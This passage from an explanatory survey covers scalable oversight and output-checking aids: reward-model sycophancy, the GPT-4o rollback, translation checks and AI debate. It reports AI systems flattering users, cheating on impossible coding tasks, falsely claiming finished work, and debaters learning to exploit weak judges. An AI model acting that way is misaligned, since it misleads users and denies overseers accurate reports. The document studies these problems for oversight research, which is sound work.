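| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, which undermines the simple explanation that annotators like flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to score agreement highly, even when the user's claim is invalid.

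Strong optimisation can also turn a small preference among raters into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, all else being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then scores 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with false claims 10% of the time would then do so about 45% of the time.

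Whether this happens depends on which answer the reward model scores higher for a given prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken belief from the user, and had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers endorsing the mistake had a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

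Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. The high figure for Chatbot Arena in the last column fits this idea. But the three collections differ in many other ways, and the strongest overall preference for agreement is in HH-RLHF, whose annotators only imagined being the user.

One possible remedy is to penalize a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires reliably detecting both the mistake and the agreement, and if annotators could do that, much of the problem would not arise.

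Replacing human raters with a model judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

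### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this reward, together with changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case therefore doesn't show how much the buttons contributed on their own.

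OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. A small group of users tried the model, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results. If people's approval helps train a model, a test based on the same kind of approval is unlikely to reveal that they are approving of the wrong things.

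The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural concerns even when user tests looked good.

This case is stronger evidence than a laboratory study would be that flawed approval signals can affect a widely used product. But people noticed the problem within days because the model's tone was visible across many conversations. An update that made a model's wrong answers about drug interactions more convincing could go unnoticed much longer, since the answers would seem competent to users. The case also shows that rewards can restrain sycophancy, because the main reward signal had apparently done so before the update.

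### When reviewers depend on AI research

The same selection could affect AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next was secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research had no hidden goals.

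Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is judging how well a model's behaviour in an honesty test predicts its behaviour after release. If developers train agents on people's ratings of such work, the agents learn to produce research that reviewers approve of. Reviewers can correct the errors they notice, so most of the remaining errors will be ones they miss.

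In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. But a mistaken safety assessment might be exposed only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

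- Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same training may all make the same mistake.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review.
- Some future arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow at all.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when reviewers combine many results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in ten.

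The argument about selection is sound, and the worked example of persuasive errors illustrates the mechanism, but how much the mechanism matters in practice is uncertain because Bowkis and colleagues report no new experiment. They do cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. These rates are worrying, but the testers caught the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

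The comparison with human research is also open to question. Scientists write to persuade reviewers and employers too, so agents' errors will be better hidden only if training selects for approval more strongly than academic careers do. That seems plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Unfamiliar mistakes might also be easier to spot, because no colleague would make them. And, as with better translation systems, hidden errors can make up a larger share of all errors without there being more of them.

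Developers can also train agents on tasks with checkable results, such as proofs and programs, where a persuasive error earns no reward if the check is thorough. Bowkis and colleagues reply that good performance on those tasks may not carry over to matters of judgement, and that nobody can confirm that it does without a way to assess the judgements. They therefore propose experiments on tasks that experts can check but the AI's supervisors can't. Researchers could then give the supervisors different kinds of help and measure how many more errors they catch.

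## Tools that help a non-expert check an output

An aid for checking outputs works if its users accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Making users more or less trusting overall is not in itself an improvement. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right translations and 60% of wrong ones. A warning that lowers these figures to 70% and 50% makes the grader more cautious but no better at telling right translations from wrong ones. An aid that changes them to 85% and 40% gives the grader information they lacked.

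### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating an output back into the source language so that a reader can compare it with the original. For example, a physician who knows no Chinese can read the original English text next to an English translation of the Chinese output.

Translating the output back into English could expose the kidney-medicine error that Deng and colleagues cite. An accurate back-translation would read "keep taking" where the original English instruction was to "hold" the medicine, and any English speaker could see the contradiction.

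Back-translation can also hide an error. If a system translates an idiom word for word, the result may mean nothing to a foreign reader, but translating it back word for word restores the original. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, gives the example of "tit for tat", whose bad translation came back perfect. A system can also restore what the writer probably meant. Suppose a manual says that a tractor must have a certain weight, and the Finnish translation says only that it should. A back-translator that has learned from many similar manuals may write "must" because such manuals usually do. The English reader then sees two matching sentences and can't tell that the Finnish version turns a requirement into a suggestion.

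Oksanen tested back-translation as a check by planting errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and training a small language model to translate them back into English. Training on the manufacturer's other manuals raised the model's translation-quality scores, but the model then hid many errors that its untrained version had shown, especially weakened obligations. The experiment shows that a model can become less useful for finding errors as its translations improve. A general translation system would probably hide fewer errors, because 69% of the text units in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in this model's training manuals.

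Translating the output back into English can also introduce errors. In one hospital example, "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness" came back from Chinese as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness". Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so the translation back into English probably caused the change, but a physician who knows no Chinese can't tell.

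These two faults limit even an attentive reader. If back-translation hides the errors in 20% of wrong translations and makes 10% of correct ones look wrong, a reader who rejects every mismatch will still accept 20% of the wrong translations and only 90% of the correct ones.

Back-translation also helps only people who know the source language. A museum visitor who spoke no Spanish would have got back another Spanish sentence.

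### Confidence without better translations

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for online forms, such as a request to a hotel, and translated them into Czech or Estonian. Depending on the message, they also saw a back-translation, highlights on words that might cause errors, suggested paraphrases or some combination. They could reword their English until they were satisfied. Native speakers then rated the translations.

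Back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. When participants who saw only a back-translation revised their English text, the translation matched it better, by 0.33 points, but the English matched their intended message less well, by 0.24 points, which may partly explain the lack of significant improvement.

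Two of the revisions show how unpredictable rewording can be. The system had translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and one participant fixed the mistake by changing "English" to "English language". Another participant replaced "expired" with "out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech translation then meant the card had become obsolete.

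The extra confidence may have been justified, because most of the translations were good, with an average quality rating of 4.19 out of 5. But confidence and quality were barely correlated (0.14). Participants didn't have to accept or reject finished translations, so the experiment can't show whether back-translation helped them tell good translations from bad ones.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. Developers train a model on source texts and translations that people have scored, and the model learns to predict the score of a new translation given only its source text. Many of these models build on multilingual language models, which represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Some also mark the words that seem wrong and estimate how serious each error is.

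Another method, which takes less computation, uses the probabilities the translation system assigned to its own words. Highlights that Zouhar and colleagues based on these probabilities did not help participants. The probabilities are a poor guide to wrong numbers or names, which are often the errors that matter most.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared quality estimation with back-translation. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of the two aids. Bilingual physicians had judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

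The quality model's scores were hard to interpret, so Mehandru and colleagues converted them into three labels: consistent with the source, keeps most of the meaning, and keeps only some of the meaning. A physician who gave out only translations labeled "consistent" would have accepted 10 of the 15 adequate translations and 4 of the 13 inadequate ones. Also accepting those labeled "most of the meaning" would have raised these figures to 14 and 10.

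The published sample of results shows large differences between the aids on risky translations:

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
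| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Explanation of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller: don't drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Physicians who saw quality labels mostly followed them. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and 80% of these physicians withheld it. Both high-risk translations were labelled as keeping most of the meaning, which may be true of a sentence with one dangerous mistake. Neither aid helped much with the warning about painkillers.

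Yet the quality labels did better overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that adds a physician's confidence for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. The labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians with back-translation did better than those with labels on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones. Back-translation therefore seems to have exposed real errors but also made physicians doubt translations that were fine. In a hospital, the first effect may matter more, since withholding a good translation usually does less harm than handing out a dangerous one.

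The physicians preferred the quality labels. Those who saw the labels rated their confidence in using the quality system at work at 2.6 out of 5, while those who saw back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6. In contrast, back-translations made Zouhar and colleagues' participants more confident. The translations may explain the difference, since Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose error-prone sentences. If so, back-translation moved confidence in the right direction in both studies.

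### Asking the same questions of both texts

Comparing two long sentences word by word is tedious, and many differences don't matter. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed a method that directs attention to the facts. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second model removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model writes questions about those facts.
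3. The same model answers each question twice, using the source for one answer and the back-translated output for the other.
4. Software compares the answers. The user can see them side by side, or the software can average their similarity into a score.

For the kidney medicine, a question might be "What should the patient do with the medicine before speaking to the doctor?" The answer based on the source would be "hold it", while the answer based on the back-translation would be "keep taking it". This check resembles the "teach-back" that Deng and colleagues' clinicians used, in which patients explain the plan in their own words. Teach-back also tests whether the patient has understood, which AskQE can't do.

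The best version of the score measures how many words the two answers share, which is a crude measure of meaning. One of Oksanen's planted errors changed "must not be connected" to "may be connected". Both phrases contain "be" and "connected", so the usual word-overlap formula gives a similarity of 0.57, even though the change reverses the instruction. A person reading both answers would see the problem at once.

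Ki and colleagues first tested AskQE on translations of COVID-19 information in which GPT-4o had planted errors. The average score was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changed meanings. The difference was much smaller for translation systems' own errors in biomedical texts. Translations without significant errors averaged 0.736, and those with critical errors averaged 0.688. AskQE also had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

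In a simulation without human users, a rule based on the scores matched experts' judgements 75.75% of the time on whether to accept a translation. The best competing measure, which compared the source with the back-translation directly, reached 68.85%. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the rule's mistakes were accepting wrong translations.

AskQE depends on an accurate back-translation. Its designers expected a good back-translation system to add errors more often than it hid them, which would make the method too cautious at worst. Oksanen's results show that this expectation can be wrong, at least when the back-translator has learned the documents' usual wording.

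### Deciding whether to share a translation

The same researchers then compared four aids in an experiment with people. For *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), they recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants imagined passing COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they chose between sharing the translation as it was and asking for a bilingual review. They decided once without help and again with one of four aids:

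- highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation model considered wrong;
- a short assessment of the translation by a language model, Llama 3;
- a back-translation by Google Translate;
- a table of AskQE's questions and answers, with mismatched answers in a different colour.

Bilingual annotators had judged that ten of the translations were safe to share, including five with minor errors, and that ten needed review. The published counts of how people changed their decisions show how each aid affected the two rates. In the table below, "right" means safe to share.

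| Aid | Right translations accepted | Wrong translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 73% → 75% | 53% → 46% |
| Written assessment | 73% → 69% | 47% → 32% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 49% → 38% |
| Question-and-answer table | 78% → 85% | 46% → 31% |

Back-translation and the question tables clearly pass the test, since both rates moved in the right direction. The group that used the tables made the best final decisions, but it was already better before it saw them. The gap between the two rates widened by about 23 points with back-translation and 22 with the tables, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other.

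The written assessments reduced false approvals by about 16 points but also made people reject more good translations. Ki and colleagues report that these assessments caused the most "over-reliance", which they define as switching from a right decision to a wrong one. In 31 of the 48 cases, people relied too much on the assessment and rejected a good translation they had first accepted.

The value of such caution depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. Half of the translations in the experiment were wrong. If the same acceptance rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, the written assessments would prevent about 8 false approvals per 1,000 translations and cause about 37 extra rejections of good ones. That would be worthwhile only if a false approval were roughly five times as harmful as an unnecessary review. Back-translation would prevent about 6 false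 approvals and 111 unnecessary reviews.

Highlights helped least and did not significantly improve overall accuracy. One participant called them "useless" because they didn't explain what the marked Spanish words meant. Participants rated the written assessments, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, so their ratings would not have revealed the differences in the table.

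Even with the best aid, people accepted nearly a third of the wrong translations. Nine of the ten wrong translations contained planted errors that the researchers classed as critical. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without an aid, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a second look.

### Highlights and transcripts in speech translation

Highlighting likely errors had more effect in Han and colleagues' game, where players read English text and could then pay to replace sentences they doubted. Of the 45 players, 15 had no extra help, 15 saw an automatic transcript of the French speech and 15 saw likely errors highlighted in the English text.

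| Help | Questions answered correctly | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Players with highlights answered the most questions correctly but had the lowest scores, because they often replaced any sentence that contained a highlight. They accepted fewer wrong sentences but also fewer right ones. Han and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, although here too people relied on the aid rather than the translation. If replacing a sentence had carried no penalty, the highlights would have helped players most.

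Transcripts seemed most useful to players with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without help. Players with basic French and fluent players both scored lower with transcripts. The fluent players may have listened less carefully. Each group had only four to six people, so the differences between them are uncertain.

The highlights were also better than an ordinary translation app could provide, because the quality model that produced them had access to a correct English version of the speech, which an ordinary app would not have.

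### Warnings and pauses for thought

An uncertainty statement, such as "I am not sure about this", can accompany any kind of output, but it helps only if it appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. A standing notice that a system can make mistakes appears equally often on both, so it can't help a user decide which outputs to doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers became somewhat better at spotting wrong answers when the wording matched the model's confidence.

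The main drawback of warnings is false alarms, which make up a growing share of warnings as systems make fewer errors. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a system puts warnings on 70% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 35 wrong ones and 190 right ones would carry a warning. Only about one warning in six would be justified, and users might learn to ignore them all.

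Real checking tools have this problem too. Oksanen trained a model to compare the English with the translation and report differences. It found most of the planted errors, but most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), an automatic back-translation check selected a fifth of 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, for review. These contained 67.1% of the major errors, but only 23.2% of the selected translations had one. A simpler score that didn't use back-translation found slightly more, 71.0%. Such checks can save an expert a great deal of work, but a user who can't consult an expert would be left with hundreds of doubtful translations.

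Numerical estimates are also hard to use because people often struggle to interpret probabilities. The physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study said they would most like a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, along with the location and type of any errors. A yes-or-no label is easier to use, but it hides how uncertain the system is.

Some interfaces are designed to make users think before they accept an output, for example by having them give their own answer first or wait. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. In an experiment cited by Ki and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that they can reduce over-reliance. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt those designs.

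Pausing also takes time and can't supply missing knowledge. Both Ki and colleagues and Mehandru and colleagues made participants decide before they saw any aid. In Ki and colleagues' study, participants still accepted about half of the wrong translations at that stage, because they couldn't work out what the Spanish meant by thinking longer. Making users stop and think is likely to help more when they could find the error but don't look for it, as with the lawyers who filed invented citations.

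### Small choices before the work begins

A non-expert may find it easier to say what they want than to check a finished product. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who ask AI systems to build websites. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided.

A user might begin with "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as page design or account rules, and asks the user to choose or rank options. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the system summarises their preferences and revises the remaining questions. Finally, it writes a detailed requirements document, which another AI system can use to build the site.

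Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 projects based on real websites. They wrote a list of requirements for each and gave it to a language model that played the user. Another model then checked what share of these requirements the final document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
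| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over free conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the gain was about 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. GPT-5's gain of 39% is the strongest result.

Simulated users are a serious limitation because they had the full list of requirements, whereas a real customer may not know what they want until they see it. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also far more successful than real people. Zhou and colleagues tested one real non-expert on ten projects, and the documents met more of the requirements as the interaction went on. That is encouraging, but one person's results are weak evidence of how other users would do.

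They also trained the questioning model with a penalty each time a user answered "don't care". The average share of requirements met rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, and reached 55.9% when they added rewards based on the correct requirements. The penalty could also discourage useful questions. A shop owner may not care about data backups until the data are gone, and a system that learned not to ask about them would be more pleasant to use but might leave out something important.

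The method reduces errors that come from misunderstanding the user, but it doesn't help much with hidden errors in the code, such as storing passwords unsafely. Zhou and colleagues leave supervising code to future work and advise against using the method in safety-critical fields.

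## Judging arguments and proofs instead of answers

Research on scalable oversight builds on the idea that people who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check a well-chosen step, quotation or objection. A museum visitor who speaks no Spanish can't judge whether "Write letters and signs of many languages" is a good translation, but can look up the original verb, "pisar", and find that it means "to step on". Similarly, a shop owner who can't read code can test a second AI system's objection that a sales program ignores refunds by running the program on a day that had a refund.

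Someone has to choose the evidence, though. The visitor has no reason to look up the verb rather than any other word, and a system that picks its own evidence may pick whatever makes its answer look right. Many proposals therefore have one AI system look for faults in another's output.

### The sandwiching test

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way to test whether such methods work. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, so the model is "sandwiched" between them. The less skilled group then tries to get work from the model that is as good as the more skilled group could have got from it. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and know little or nothing of the other.

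The experts must take no part until the end, when they score the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) bar the non-experts from using even material that experts have already written. With that material available, the test would reveal little about supervising a system that knows more than any expert.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. Some participants answered questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. Others answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY collection. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the chatbot anything.

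| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, largely by asking for things they could compare. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They asked the model whether each option was true or false, in a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

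The participants also became overconfident. The weighted vote gave 84 of the MMLU answers the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

The experiment was small, with four people on each test after the researchers excluded one from each group who had done very well without help. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People supervising a system on questions without known answers could not learn this way. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

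### Critiques and debate

A critique is an objection to an output, usually from another model. The person still has to decide whether the objection is right, but that can be much easier than finding the fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

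In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed training two equally capable AI systems to win a debate in which they argue for opposing answers, reply to each other, and are judged by a person. An answer that would have earned high ratings by being persuasive should now lose if the opponent can show what is wrong with it. For example, if one debater claims that a metal fence needs planning permission, the other can quote the exemption, and the judge has only a sentence or two to read.

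Debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible when a short quotation settles the matter, but less so when a false argument has hundreds of steps and neither debater can easily find the bad one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Arguing about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters and advisers had read. Each turn, debaters and advisers could write up to a set length and include short quotations, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

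| Who argued | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% right | 74% right |
| GPT-4 | 78% right | 80% right |

The judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand and began with confidence close to 50%. A single human adviser brought them to 74%, and adding an opponent raised that by another ten points. So about 70% of the improvement over guessing came from what the two settings shared, mainly genuine quotations and the chance to ask questions. Quotations don't explain the last ten points, because single advisers quoted more text per round than debaters.

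In debates, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by pointing out what the other side left out. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser, a dishonest adviser had withheld the key evidence and the judge had failed to draw it out. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed a chance to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

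GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. The lack of benefit from debate with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about current systems, which argue much better. The human result is also limited, because only 19 people took part, most of them experienced debaters, and they took turns as judges.

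Michael and colleagues also point out that their judges lacked access to a text, which may not be like lacking skill. The judges could understand any passage once they saw it. The museum visitors could see the whole Spanish sentence, but a guarantee that it was genuine would not have helped them read it.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. The story was again hidden from judges. With debate, human judges were 88% accurate and weaker model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without the story or any arguments. These 28-point gains are not directly comparable to the ten points Michael and colleagues found, because they are measured against judges who had no evidence at all and so include everything the judges learned about the story.

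Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. These judges could see the whole problem, so the debaters' only advantage was skill. The gains over a single adviser were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrinks when the judge can see the story, which suggests that debate had helped partly by finding the right passage.

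Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic to a proposer arguing alone cut the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

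The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the objection instead of summarising it. This is a reasonable hypothesis more than an established rule, because it rests on only five combinations. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique. Similarly, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with simpler methods, and that the strongest of the simpler methods was showing the judge two separate arguments without rebuttals. Seeing the opposing case may therefore help the judge more than the exchange that follows it.

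But an opposing argument can also mislead. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for and against commonsense answers, people found the right answers less plausible than before, while their view of the wrong ones hardly changed. The arguments included no evidence that readers could verify, so readers could judge them only by how persuasive they were.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

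*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant human experiment. It had 507 participants, and no text was hidden from them. They chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side wrote three turns of at most 100 words.

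| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise after a debate was statistically significant, while the single adviser made no reliable difference. This is encouraging because the debaters and judges differed in knowledge and skill. However, the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have improved partly because unsure people changed their guesses. No group answered twice without reading anything, so the size of this effect is unknown. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that chance could have produced the nine-point gap between their final scores.

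People were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. Carro and colleagues improved on this by combining people's judgments. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Voting can help once each judge is right more often than not. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

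People were also somewhat more likely to be right when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could keep the confident answers and send the rest to an expert, though about a quarter of the answers kept would still be wrong.

Model judges responded less predictably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, found that model judges did better than people. The study recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 70.1% of the time, while models imitating people with the same backgrounds were right 78.5%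 of the time. Whether a developer can replace human judges with models seems to depend heavily on the model and the subject.

These experiments all used debate to help a judge reach a decision, but debate was originally meant for training models. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which training with a weaker model as judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics, but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues raise a further doubt about using debate to assess research, because often no single step settles the question and the judge has to weigh many results that may share the same mistake.

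### Repeating small checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (September 2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out how many checks an answer must pass before a person should believe it. They adapted the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, who may be lying, and accepts a claim only if the prover passes enough tests. The usual theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but their version replaces the verifier with a person who does.

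Their example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. A failed check ends the review. Two numbers describe each round:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
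- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A false claim is sure to be exposed only if the check is one that reveals the problem and the person does it properly. The chance of that is at least *c*(1 − *q*). So the chance that a false claim passes one round, and then *n* rounds, is at most:

one round: 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

*n* rounds: (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

Suppose each check has a 50% chance (*q*) of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one. A true claim also has to survive every round, which the theory guarantees only if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The table assumes that the model always supplies what the reviewer asks for.

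| Checks done correctly | Rounds needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| 50% | 11 | 4.2% | 0.05% |

Repetition can make up for careless checking when claims are false, but the guarantee for true claims soon becomes worthless. If *c* is zero, repetition provides no protection. These are worst-case limits, and a careless reviewer might do much better in practice.

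Breaking a task into small checks can still be worthwhile because people do small checks more reliably. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would expose any error, but they assume the person manages this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. Five quick random tests, each with a 50% chance of exposing an error, lower this limit to 3.3%. The reliability figures are assumptions, and no people took part in the study.

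The method works badly when an error affects only a small part of the answer. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If checking is 90% reliable, the reviewer would need more than 300 checks without finding an error to reach the 5% target. Going through all 100 requirements once would be less work.

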